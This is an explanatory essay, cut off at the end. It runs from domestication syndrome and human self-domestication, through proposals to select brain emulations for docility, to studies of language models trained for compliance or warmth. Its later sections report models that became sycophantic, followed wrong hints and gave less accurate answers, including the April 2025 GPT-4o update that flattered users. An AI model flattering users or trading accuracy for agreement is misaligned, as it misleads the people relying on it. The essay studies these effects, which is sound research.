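Several teams have reported signs of selection near neural crest genes in domestic animals, including dogs, cats, horses, rabbits and camels. *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* (Rubio and Summers, 2022) looked at such genes in domesticated species and their wild relatives. According to *WBSCR Locus* (Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues, 2025), the study covered 15 pairs of species and found more sites in the domestic animals' genes where protein-altering changes were relatively frequent. Selection may have favoured these changes, but small domestic populations also accumulate slightly harmful changes in all kinds of genes, so the finding supports the hypothesis only if the excess is greater in neural crest genes than in others.

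Even clear signs of selection near a neural crest gene would not show that people had selected for tameness, because such genes usually have several functions. *SOX2*, which lies near a sign of selection in domestic rabbits, helps to keep embryonic stem cells unspecialised, slows the formation of nerve cells and prevents neural crest cells from forming. Selection could have acted on any of these functions, and Johnsson and colleagues criticise the label "neural crest gene" for singling out one of them.

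People may also have selected for colour. Pigment cells come from the neural crest, so if horse breeders like white markings, their choices will leave signs of selection at neural crest genes even if they ignore temperament.

A sweep can also cover several genes, and a single change in the DNA can affect several neighbouring genes. Geneticists have linked sociability in dogs to four insertions of mobile DNA in one region of the genome. Shepelev and colleagues report that insertions in this region alter the activity of several genes at once, including *GTF2I*, which influences the balance between excitation and inhibition in the brain, and *BAZ1B*, which helps neural crest cells migrate. A biologist who knew only that selection had acted on this region could plausibly explain it by either gene.

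Chance will also produce some matches. Suppose an animal has 20,000 genes, 500 of them have a known role in the neural crest, and a scan picks out 250 genes for reasons unrelated to the neural crest. The scan will include about six neural crest genes on average, and one scan in ten will include ten or more. In practice, researchers don't know how many matches to expect by chance, because they have no agreed list of neural crest genes and a scan doesn't pick genes evenly. In one comparison of dogs and wolves, hundreds of gene categories stood out, and three of them, all categories of *Wnt* genes, were part of the support for the hypothesis.

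Scans for sweeps are also badly suited to testing this hypothesis. They work best when one variant with a large effect has spread recently, but Wilkins's group expects small changes in many genes that began thousands of years ago. If the hypothesis is right, most of the important changes may have left no detectable sweep, and the sweeps researchers do find may come from later breeding.

### The dispute between Johnsson and Wilkins

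Johnsson and colleagues object that many of the traits are far from universal, that the genetic evidence is weak, and that a shared set of traits would not require a shared mechanism. Variation in most complex traits comes from a very large number of genes, including many with no obvious connection to the trait. Tameness probably depends on very many genes active in the brain, so neural crest cells may account for only a small share of it. If so, selecting for tameness would have little effect on coats or faces through these cells, by the same reasoning as in the dog example.

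They also argue that linkage could produce similar changes in different species, because mammals have kept many genes in the same order. But the low-fear variant would also have to sit beside the white-patch variant in each species, and the shared gene order doesn't make that likely.

Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2021), in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained*, defended their idea. They pointed to the signs of selection near neural crest genes and, according to Gleeson and Wilson, named three results that would refute it:

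- Removing neural crest cells from embryos does not cause the expected changes in the tissues that come from them.
- Domestic animals do not have significantly fewer neural crest cells than their wild counterparts.
- Domestic animals have no mutations in neural crest genes.

Two of these are very unlikely to occur whether the hypothesis is right or wrong. Biologists already know that removing neural crest cells damages the face and forebrain. They also know that many domestic animals have mutations in neural crest genes, because such mutations cause white coats.

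Counting the neural crest cells is a much better test. In 2014 Wilkins and colleagues proposed a similar one, which was to mark neural crest cells from domestic chickens with a glowing protein and transplant them into junglefowl embryos. If their hypothesis was right, the transplanted cells should be less active than the junglefowl's own. They wrote that finding completely normal neural crest cells in domestic animals would refute the hypothesis. In 2021 Johnsson's group noted that no such experiments had appeared, and suspected that they were difficult to do.

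Tame and unselected foxes would be even better than chickens and junglefowl for comparing neural crest cell counts, because breeders have selected chickens for meat, eggs and plumage as well as temperament. If tame fox embryos had as many of these cells as unselected ones, and the cells reached the adrenal glands just as quickly, a shortage of them could not explain the foxes' tameness. If tame embryos had fewer, researchers would still have to rule out that Star or another spotting variant had spread by chance and reduced the number. They could cross the two lines and check whether the pups with fewer cells were also calmer.

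## What would selection for docility carry along in human minds?

No experiment has bred people for tameness, but some anthropologists think our ancestors became tamer because groups killed, expelled or refused to mate with their most violent members over many generations. This hypothesis is called human self-domestication. If it is right, living humans are an example of what selection against aggression does to a species that can talk and plan.

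Darwin rejected the idea that humans are domesticated. His reason, quoted in *Human Social Evolution*, was that nobody has ever controlled human breeding for long. The anthropologist Franz Boas later noticed that humans share several traits with domestic animals, including short faces and the lack of a breeding season. He attributed these traits partly to sheltered living and soft, processed food, so his explanation of the face didn't involve temperament.

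### Hot aggression and planned aggression

Humans wage wars, which is an obvious objection to the idea that they were selected for docility. Richard Wrangham, one of the three biologists who proposed the neural crest hypothesis, answers it in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) by claiming that selection reduced only reactive aggression, the immediate response to a threat or an insult, as in a bar fight. In his view, it did not reduce proactive aggression, which is planned and has a goal, as in an ambush. *Human Social Evolution* likewise rates humans as low in reactive aggression and high in proactive aggression compared with other primates.

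In his explanation, language let the ordinary members of a group conspire to kill a bully who would have beaten any of them alone. Men who lost their tempers and attacked others were more likely to be executed, while the men who planned the executions survived. These planned killings would have selected against hot aggression.

The many-trait equation shows how reactive aggression could fall without planned aggression. If some genes make people prone to both, selection against hot tempers also reduces planned violence. But if good conspirators left more children, that direct selection for planned aggression may cancel the reduction. Chimpanzees show both kinds of aggression. Bonobos show less planned aggression and milder reactive aggression, so the two seem to have fallen together in bonobos, but the other apes don't settle which outcome is normal.

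Anyone selecting people for docility would face the same problem. The easiest test is to frustrate or insult someone, or give them tedious orders, and see whether they stay calm. This measures reactive aggression, but someone planning harm also has good reason to stay calm. In questionnaires, people who report one kind of aggression tend to report the other, so choosing calm people would probably reduce planned harm on average. But the questionnaires cover only past behavior, and someone who has never planned to hurt anyone may never have had a reason to.

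### Skulls, faces and *BAZ1B*

The physical evidence for self-domestication comes mainly from skulls. Compared with earlier humans, *Homo sapiens* has a shorter and flatter face, weaker brow ridges and smaller teeth, and the sexes differ less. Supporters of the idea date these changes to more than 300,000 years ago and compare them with the short muzzles and small teeth of domestic animals.

The animal evidence for those traits is poor, which weakens the comparison with humans. The skulls of tame foxes hardly differ from those of unselected foxes. *Human Social Evolution* also reports white spotting and altered stress hormones in foxes bred for aggression, so traits on the domestication list are not reliable signs of selection for calmness. Brain size doesn't support the comparison either, because by the same account human brains grew through most of the history of our genus and shrank by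 about 10 per cent only in the last 10,000 years, long after human faces had changed.

Bonobos are the usual example of an ape that domesticated itself, but they don't fit the idea that selection against aggression makes the sexes more alike. Male bonobos weigh 1.35 times as much as females, a higher ratio than in chimpanzees (1.31) or humans (1.16).

The genetic evidence centres on *BAZ1B*, a gene that neural crest cells need to migrate correctly. In 2019 Matteo Zanella, Cedric Boeckx and colleagues studied neural crest cells grown from people who were missing one copy of the gene or had an extra one, and they also reduced its activity in the laboratory. They found that *BAZ1B* influences many other genes in these cells, and that an unusually large number of those genes carry changes found in modern humans but not in Neanderthals. Boeckx called this the first experimental validation of the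 neural crest version of self-domestication. The experiments link *BAZ1B* to facial development, but they can't show that the change in the face accompanied a change in temperament, or that selection for temperament caused it.

Williams syndrome, a rare human condition, suggests that facial features and friendliness can have separate genetic causes. People with the syndrome lack one copy of a stretch of chromosome 7 that includes *BAZ1B* and usually about two dozen other genes. They have distinctive faces and are exceptionally friendly, even to strangers. According to Shepelev and colleagues, the best candidates for the friendliness are two other genes in the same stretch, *GTF2I* and *GTF2IRD1*, while biologists attribute the facial features to *BAZ1B*. If so, the traits occur together because the deletion removes neighbouring genes at once, and evolution could have changed the human face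 through *BAZ1B* without making anyone friendlier.

Williams syndrome also involves anxiety and intellectual disability. People with the syndrome are drawn to strangers but worry a great deal about other things, which suggests that friendliness and calmness are separate traits.

Other researchers have compared signs of selection in human and animal DNA. *Human Social Evolution* cites 15 genes that show these signs in both modern humans and dogs, four of which have some connection with domestication traits. Chance could explain four matches, as it could explain the few matches in the animal scans.

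### Self-control instead of calmness

The same paper proposes that human evolution selected for emotional control rather than for weaker aggression. It describes two overlapping stages. First, our ancestors began to communicate through mime and make music together, which required them to adjust their feelings to the group's. Later, language let speakers direct what listeners imagined, so people had to manage reactions to things that weren't in front of them. Humans can therefore hold back, moderate or summon anger as the situation and their society require.

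On this account, we resemble other highly social mammals more than farm animals. Dogs find it harder than wolves to cooperate with their own kind, whereas cooperation is humans' greatest strength. The rival explanations overlap, because some supporters of self-domestication, including Brian Hare, also consider self-control central. They differ most over what happened to anger. If selection weakened it, people should stay calm even when nothing restrains them. If selection strengthened self-control instead, people still have the anger and can release it when their group approves, which fits the history of warfare well.

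Two people who stay equally calm when insulted in a docility test may do so for different reasons. One may hardly feel the insult, while the other is furious and hides it. The second may behave differently when exhausted or when there is no longer a reason to hide the anger. A test that records only behaviour would give both the same score, so anyone using it to select people would not know which kind of calmness they had selected.

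### Copying people as workers

Breeding humans for docility would be slow, and few people would defend trying. Some economists and philosophers have considered brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would make selection much faster. An emulation is a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. The person scanned is the template. An emulation's owner could copy it like any other program, so a handful of people could become the templates for a huge workforce.

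The economist Robin Hanson described such a society in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. In his scenario, ems reproduce as exact copies, often in whole teams, and earn barely enough to pay for the hardware that runs them. Most do one short task and are then deleted. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects all ems to be copied from only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, most of them among the most productive alive.

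In the abstract of *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson predicted that fast, cheap copying of minds could make Darwinian evolution of human values powerful again. People willing to be copied into hard or short lives would come to outnumber those who refused. A workforce could therefore come to accept such lives even if no employer deliberately selected for docility.

### What Shulman and Bostrom expect

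Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) focuses on loyalty more than obedience. It argues that competition will favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Owners could save an emulation at its most productive moment, copy that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. This might increase output severalfold, but only if the copies don't try to escape.

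Owners could find reliable templates by putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations and by inspecting their software. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and views about personal identity. For example, someone who thinks they survive as long as a similar copy does may not mind being deleted. Shulman also proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one before its experiences can change its values.

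The side effects Shulman mentions come mostly from altering minds. He writes that experiments with an emulation's software would leave most of the altered copies impaired or mentally ill. A few might become more productive, and competition could force everyone to adopt a change that raises output even if it also raises the risk of insanity or different values. He doesn't make the same argument about choosing among unaltered people, although an employer who selects them for one trait also gets their other traits.

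In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the most profitable workers would willingly accept subsistence wages and even give any surplus back to their owners. He writes, "Investors may create such workers by copying those workers who are compliant." He thinks owners could get much of the compliance they want just by choosing among existing characters. After training, the best workers would be "used like studs", as templates for millions of copies a day.

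Bostrom does discuss one possible side effect at length, a change in happiness. Cheerful people might be more creative and more easily distracted, and an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might produce more work in most jobs. If so, selecting productive workers would also select unhappy ones. He considers it just as possible that joyful eagerness works best, in which case the emulations might have very good lives. We can't infer from either possibility how selecting for docility would affect happiness, because a person may obey out of contentment or fear.

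One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of this chapter, thought it fanciful that employers would choose people eager to hand over their income. Employers would need only people who agree to make copies that will earn little. If many people agree to that, employers will hardly need to select, and the side effects will be small.

### Would employers want docile workers?

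Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan disagreed about docility. In a review for Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, uncomplaining workaholics with little private life. Caplan (2016) then predicted that most ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality. He expected humans to feel little sympathy for software, to control whom they copied, and to choose docile people because they are cheaper to control. He wrote that ems, like farm animals, are "bred for docility", so there would be little danger of organised rebellion.

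Caplan was answering Hanson's post *The Future of Slavery*, which had already disputed Caplan's view of ems. Hanson wrote that he had found little emphasis on docility in research on how employers choose workers or how slave owners chose slaves. Full control over a worker suits simple tasks that an overseer can watch, such as rowing a galley, but complex work depends on motivation and gives workers many chances for sabotage. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he added that docility doesn't suit creative work or jobs that require initiative or persuasion, and doesn't describe today's most productive workers well. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that he had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and had not seen any claim that robot-like people were the best in modern jobs.

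Hanson's historical evidence is less one-sided than he suggests. He reports that buyers in the American South paid more for enslaved people whom the seller guaranteed not to run away. This shows that buyers valued a lower risk of resistance, though the guarantee isn't a measure of docility. Caplan also points out that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who used violence to make them submit. This, too, suggests that owners cared about docility, but it doesn't show that they would have given up skill for it.

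A passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib supports Hanson's view of the kind of work ems would do. Employers hire janitors today partly because lawyers cost more. Once copying makes every skill equally plentiful, skilled ems will cost little more than unskilled ones, so employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. The larger the share of complex work, the more an employer loses by choosing templates for their obedience.

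Suppose that docility and productivity both follow bell curves and are uncorrelated. An employer who picks the top one in a million people on productivity alone gets people who average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean. An employer who gives both traits equal weight gets people who average about 3.5 on each, or about 3.1 if the traits have a correlation of −0.2. Giving docility equal weight would therefore lower their average productivity by between 1.4 and 1.8 standard deviations, which an employer would accept only if disobedience were expensive.

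### Frightened people can be docile too

*The Future of Slavery* makes the most useful claim about side effects, though Hanson spends only a few sentences on it. Docility is related to submissiveness and dependence. Of the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality, Hanson says these characteristics correlate most strongly with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, angry or low. They also rise with agreeableness and fall with openness, which covers curiosity and imagination. He gives the directions of these correlations but no figures.

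Selecting foxes for tameness produced animals with less fear and lower stress hormones. If Hanson is right, selecting people for docility could do the opposite, because many people submit out of fear. Someone scoring foxes can see fear when an animal backs away, and excludes that animal. An employer who counts only how often a person obeys may choose frightened people without noticing. So the fox results can't be assumed to hold for human templates, even if Belyaev was right about foxes.

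Hanson raises another drawback in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman. He argues that genes and culture have long adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further would weaken other traits, such as mental agility. The argument loses strength because evolution favored people who looked after their own children as well as their group, which is not the loyalty an owner wants. An owner might be able to select against that divided loyalty without making anyone's thinking less agile.

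### Why copying is not breeding

Caplan and Bostrom both use the language of breeding, but copying a template preserves more than breeding does. When a breeder mates two animals, recombination shuffles their genes, so the pups inherit only some of what made their parents calm. A copy inherits everything from its template, including what the person learned, so the Price equation's term for the difference between parent and offspring is zero at the moment of copying.

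| | Breeding foxes | Copying people |
|---|---|---|
| What the next generation gets | Half of each parent's genes | The whole mind, with its memories |
| Which correlation produces side effects | The genetic correlation | The correlation across existing people |
| Whether crossing can separate two traits | Sometimes, if different genes cause them | No |
| How extreme the result can be | Beyond any founder, over generations | No further than the most extreme person scanned |

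The two correlations can be quite different. Suppose strict schools made children both obedient and good at mental arithmetic, with no genetic connection between the two traits. Breeding from obedient adults would not improve the next generation's arithmetic. Copying the adults' minds would produce people who were good at arithmetic as well as obedient, because the copies would keep what the adults learned at school.

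This also changes the formula. In breeding, the side effect depended on the selection intensity, two heritabilities and the genetic correlation. In copying, no heritabilities come in, and the expected change in trait $Y$ is

$$\Delta Y = i \, r \, \sigma_Y$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation between $Y$ and docility in the people from whom the templates come.

Copying also allows much stronger selection, with an intensity of 4.95 instead of the 1.73 in the fox example. A trait with an ordinary correlation of 0.3 with docility would move by about 1.5 standard deviations in one round of selection, as far as the foxes' second trait would move in ten generations.

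Selection can continue after the first copies are made. Shulman describes training thousands of copies in different ways and using the best to build the next template. Owners would then be choosing among learned differences, and the next copies would inherit whatever else the training had changed. This would be closer to training a language model than to breeding foxes.

### The most docile person in a million

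Suppose docility follows a bell curve and a company could measure it perfectly. The most docile one in a million people would score at least about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4.95 on average. In a world of eight billion, that group would have roughly 8,000 people.

A correlation of 0.2 between docility and another trait would be low, but common for personality measures. If the chosen people average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean on docility, they will average 0.2 × 4.95, or about 1 standard deviation, above the mean on the other trait. If that trait is neuroticism, the average chosen person will be more neurotic than about 84 per cent of people.

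It is much harder to predict the trait in any one template, because the chosen people still differ from one another almost as much as everybody else does. Their standard deviation on the second trait is

$$\sigma'_Y = \sigma_Y\sqrt{1 - r^2(1 - v)}$$

where $v$ is the share of the variance in docility that remains among the chosen, here about 0.035. They are all extremely docile, so differences in docility can no longer make them differ on the second trait. But with a correlation of 0.2, docility accounted for only 4 per cent of the variance in that trait to begin with. Removing nearly all of this leaves 98 per cent of the original standard deviation.

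| Correlation with docility | Average shift, in standard deviations | Spread that remains | Templates on the other side of the ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 99.5% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 87% | 0.2% |

With a correlation of 0.2, about one template in six will be less neurotic than the average person, although the group will be well above average. About as many will be more than two standard deviations above the average person. A company that scans one person can therefore, by chance, get a peculiarity as large as the predicted side effect, in either direction.

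*Why the tails come apart* explains that the people who are most extreme on one trait usually aren't the most extreme on a correlated trait. For example, the tallest people aren't the heaviest. Similarly, the most docile person in a million will probably not be the most agreeable, the most anxious or the least curious, even if docility correlates with all of these.

The more traits a template has, the more likely at least one is to be unusual. If 20 traits are independent of docility and of one another, a given template has about a 60 per cent chance of being more than two standard deviations from average on at least one. An employer could look for such a trait before making copies, but only if somebody thought to test for it.

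A smaller pool weakens the predictable side effect but doesn't make the peculiarities less likely. The most docile of 1,000 volunteers will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in docility, and the trait that has a correlation of 0.2 with docility will shift by 0.65 standard deviations. Its spread will still be about 98 per cent of the original. If an employer requires only a willingness to have low-paid copies, and one person in ten is willing, the shift is only about 0.35 standard deviations.

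A real test would also be imperfect. If test scores had a correlation of 0.7 with true docility, the top one in a million scorers would average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean in docility. The trait with a correlation of 0.2 with docility would then shift by about 0.7 standard deviations, provided that it isn't linked to test scores in some other way, which it might be. If people stood to gain from being scanned, for instance by leaving money to their families, some would pretend to be docile. The highest scorers would then include people who are exceptionally good at pretending, a trait that has little to do with docility and that an employer would particularly want to avoid.

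### What else puts somebody at the extreme

Bell curves describe ordinary differences between people well because many small influences add up. They are less reliable at extremes that only about one person in a million reaches, where a single rare cause can matter more than all the small ones.

Williams syndrome, which tends to make people unusually friendly to strangers, is an example. Shepelev and colleagues report that it occurs in between one in 7,000 and one in 20,000 newborns, so a million people would include roughly 50 to 140 with the syndrome. If a company searched for the people friendliest to strangers, many of the highest scorers could come from this small group. The company would then also be selecting for their anxiety and learning difficulties, even if those traits were only weakly correlated with friendliness in everybody else.

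Friendliness and docility are different traits, and a company looking for skilled workers would notice an intellectual disability. But extreme docility can have other unusual causes, such as years of abuse or a rare brain condition, with some effects that would be harder to detect. A correlation measured in ordinary people would be the wrong one to use in those cases.

Volunteering for a scan also selects people. Hanson expects the first ems to come from destructive scans of highly paid volunteers at the peak of their careers. A reader's review on Hardcover's *The Age of Em* page suggests that people who agree to this probably have other unusual qualities. One is likely a willingness to take enormous risks, which fits poorly with submissiveness. Hanson thinks scans of promising young children would soon follow. That would avoid this problem, but a child's docility is a poor guide to how docile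 the adult will be.

### A founder effect in which the founders never mix

The same review argues that if a few hundred people supply nearly all ems, their individual peculiarities will matter more than overall trends. This resembles a founder effect, but a template's peculiarities are more persistent than an animal founder's. When Belyaev's 130 foxes bred, recombination mixed their genetic variants across thousands of descendants, so a founder that was calm and sickly for separate genetic reasons could have some descendants that were calm and healthy. Emulations are copied without recombination, so if one is calm and in some sense sickly, all its copies are too. To separate the two traits, the owner has to alter the emulation, retrain it or choose somebody else.

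The peculiarities matter less when more templates share the work. Across $n$ templates with equal numbers of copies, the average of a trait typically differs from its predicted value by $\sigma'_Y/\sqrt{n}$. With 500 templates, that is about 0.04 standard deviations, so the predictable shift of 1 standard deviation would be far larger and the reviewer would be wrong about the workforce as a whole. But employers would not copy everyone equally. If ten of the 500 did half the work, the figure would rise to about 0.16, as if there were only 39 equally common templates.

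The reviewer's point is much stronger within a single job, because Hanson expects all the workers who do a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained em. The typical deviation is then 0.98 standard deviations, about the same as the predictable shift.

Copies of one person also fail together. Suppose one in 100 of the most docile people would turn on an employer in some rare situation. If 1,000 different people held the jobs, about ten would do so. If 1,000 copies of one such person held them, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none would and a 1 per cent chance that all would. The expected number is ten in both cases. Shulman's practice of returning copies to a saved state would keep their loyalties from drifting apart, but it would also keep any hidden flaw identical in every copy.

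## Do AI models trained to comply acquire traits nobody trained for?

A company that offers a language model also runs many copies of one original, but it trains that original instead of choosing it from existing people. Part of the training rewards compliance, the tendency to do what the user or developer asks. The closest experiments on the side effects of rewarding compliance rewarded something else, such as correct arithmetic or a warm tone, so they are only indirect evidence.

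### How training rewards preferred answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

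Each training update resembles a generation in a breeding programme. The model's possible answers are the population, and the ratings determine which become more common. Any other quality that highly rated answers tend to have should become more common too.

One such trait is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues of the human ratings in one of Anthropic's data sets. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

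### Correct arithmetic and wrong hints

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation to reinforcement learning and cite Belyaev's foxes as a precedent. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but training makes it more or less common anyway. For a trait that shows in the text of an answer, the equation reduces to

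$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is its level in a particular answer, and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers contain an apology, and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The remaining answers become 0.95 times as likely on average, because the probabilities must add to one. The covariance of $\omega$ and $s$ is 0.04, so the share of apologetic answers rises from 20 to 24 per cent.

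The researchers first simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Each response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality responses and declined when it was more common among low-quality ones, so a correlated response can occur without genes.

They then trained a real but small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice sums such as (36 + 22) × 6. Most versions included a hint with every question, for example that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance events in training. Each run had 100 updates, each based on 16 new questions with eight answers to each.

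The researchers measured sycophancy on 512 separate questions, giving only wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it with how often the model chose that same option when the hint named a different wrong one. A score of 0 means hints make no difference, and 1 means the model always copies them.

| How often training hints were right | Reward for always copying | Influence of wrong hints after training |
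|---|---|---|
| No hints | – | Near 0 |
| 10% | 10% | Near 0 |
| 25% | 25% | Near 0 |
| 50% | 50% | Model followed almost every hint |
| 75% | 75% | Model followed almost every hint |
| 90% | 90% | Model followed almost every hint |

With four options, guessing gets 25 per cent of the possible reward, so a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time contains no information, and the model didn't learn to use it. When hints were right only 10 per cent of the time, a model that couldn't do the sums could have raised its reward slightly, to 30 per cent, by avoiding the suggested option. It would then have scored about −0.33 on the sycophancy measure, so these models apparently didn't learn to do that either.

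### Was following the hints really a side effect?

In every version, the equation's estimate of the final change in sycophancy was within 0.033 of the measured change. The equation is true by definition, so a large gap would have meant only that the researchers had made a mistake or taken too few samples. They also needed the updated model to calculate each estimate. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting. Similarly, a breeder can work out after the breeding season how much the choice of parents changed the herd.

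A more serious problem is that following hints itself earned reward. In the arithmetic experiment, copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing, whereas the trait in the simulation had no effect on reward. In terms of the many-trait equation, selection acted directly on hint-following, as it would on floppy ears if the breeders liked them. Rewarding correct answers did lead the model to copy wrong hints, which nobody wanted, but this is better evidence that models learn shortcuts than that rewarding one trait also produces unrelated ones.

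Calling the behaviour sycophancy is also debatable. Somebody who is bad at arithmetic has good reason to trust advice that is right nine times in ten. The test gave only wrong hints, so it couldn't distinguish deference to the user from reliance on a source that had been useful in training. Some of the hints came from "another person" instead of the user.

The paper's description of the foxes relies on Trut's 1999 article and mentions floppy ears and shorter, wider snouts. These are among the weakest examples available, since the ears and skulls of tame foxes hardly differ from those of unselected ones. The paper's mathematics doesn't depend on the foxes, though.

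### Changes inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also looked for traits nobody trained for that don't show in the model's text. They trained a model with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on school arithmetic problems, rewarding correct final answers. The traits they followed were 15 of the 32,768 features, or patterns of activity inside the network, that a tool called a sparse autoencoder picked out.

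| Features followed | Correlation with correct answers before training | Usual change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Five most positive | 0.25 to 0.27 | More active |
| Five most negative | −0.37 to −0.40 | Less active |
| Five neutral | About 0 | Little overall change |

Most of the change came in the first three to five of 20 updates, although the share of correct answers kept growing, from 16 to 63 per cent. The equation's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes across the ten non-neutral features.

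In that experiment, only the later layers of the network could change, so a given answer always produced the same feature activity. When the researchers let all the layers change, the same text could produce different activity after training. For one feature, this change outweighed the effect of selection. The first three updates favoured answers with more of the feature, which would have raised its level by about 0.10. But the altered network also responded less strongly to the same text, which lowered the level by about 0.15, so overall it fell by about 0.05. A breeder would see something similar if calm foxes had the most pups but the pups were consistently less calm than their parents.

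The effective sample sizes for these first updates were small because a few answers received most of the weight. The researchers repeated the measurement with fresh samples and found the same opposing changes in all three runs.

This experiment comes closer to showing true hitchhiking than the one with arithmetic hints, because the reward took no account of the features. Some of the features may still help the model get the sums right, in which case they aren't true hitchhikers. The researchers did not work out what any of the features represent, so we can't tell whether the changes involve flattery, caution or anything else a user would notice. Both experiments used small models and short training runs, and neither rewarded compliance.

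### Training models to sound warm

Warmth is closer to what the fox breeders selected for. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher first reported an experiment on it in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), adds a third model to two of the controls.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models of different sizes, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. They tested each model before and after this training on questions with correct answers.

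| Test | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. After adjusting for model and test, the researchers estimated that the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The abstract's larger figure of 10 to 30 points presumably describes the harder conditions.

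When a user stated a wrong belief along with the question, warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. The gap was about 7 points when the user stated no belief, so the extra tendency to go along with the user accounts for only about 4 points.

The controls are unusually thorough:

- **Cold training.** Three of the models also learned from the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. Their error rates changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, and they made consistently fewer errors than the warm models.
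- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877. After allowing for length, the researchers still found a rise of 7.0 points.
- **General ability.** Scores on broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Harmful requests.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often.
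- **Instructions.** Simply telling a model to be warm, without further training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

The warm, cold and original models correspond to the tame, aggressive and unselected foxes. Warm training was repeated on five models, whereas the fox experiment had only one tame line. If warm training had no general effect on accuracy, all five models would get worse by chance only one time in 32. But the repeats aren't fully independent, because all five models learned from the same rewritten responses.

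### Did warmth itself cause the errors?

GPT-4o may have changed more than the tone when it rewrote the responses. The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen messages with the originals. If 2 per cent of the warm rewrites had lost a correction or a warning, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 36 per cent of the time. Results from the cold models can't rule out such losses, because those models were trained on different rewrites.

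The researchers also count validating language as part of warmth. Telling users that their feelings make sense is close to telling them that their beliefs do, so the training examples may have taught some of the sycophancy directly. Similarly, some of the foxes may curl their tails as part of the friendly behaviour that the breeders were selecting for.

Even so, the results from the cold models make it unlikely that additional training in itself caused the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so a model could have learned warmth and accommodation together from its original training text. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness. The warm models learned from examples without any new ratings, so the second explanation works only if earlier post-training had already linked warmth to accommodation.

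The warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals did, which suggests that friendliness and compliance are not parts of one general docility. They were, however, more willing to accept false statements. Side effects can also be beneficial. One of the cold models became slightly more accurate than the original, and rewarding helpful answers should also improve accuracy wherever the most helpful answers tend to be the accurate ones.

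### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement about it, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

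The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

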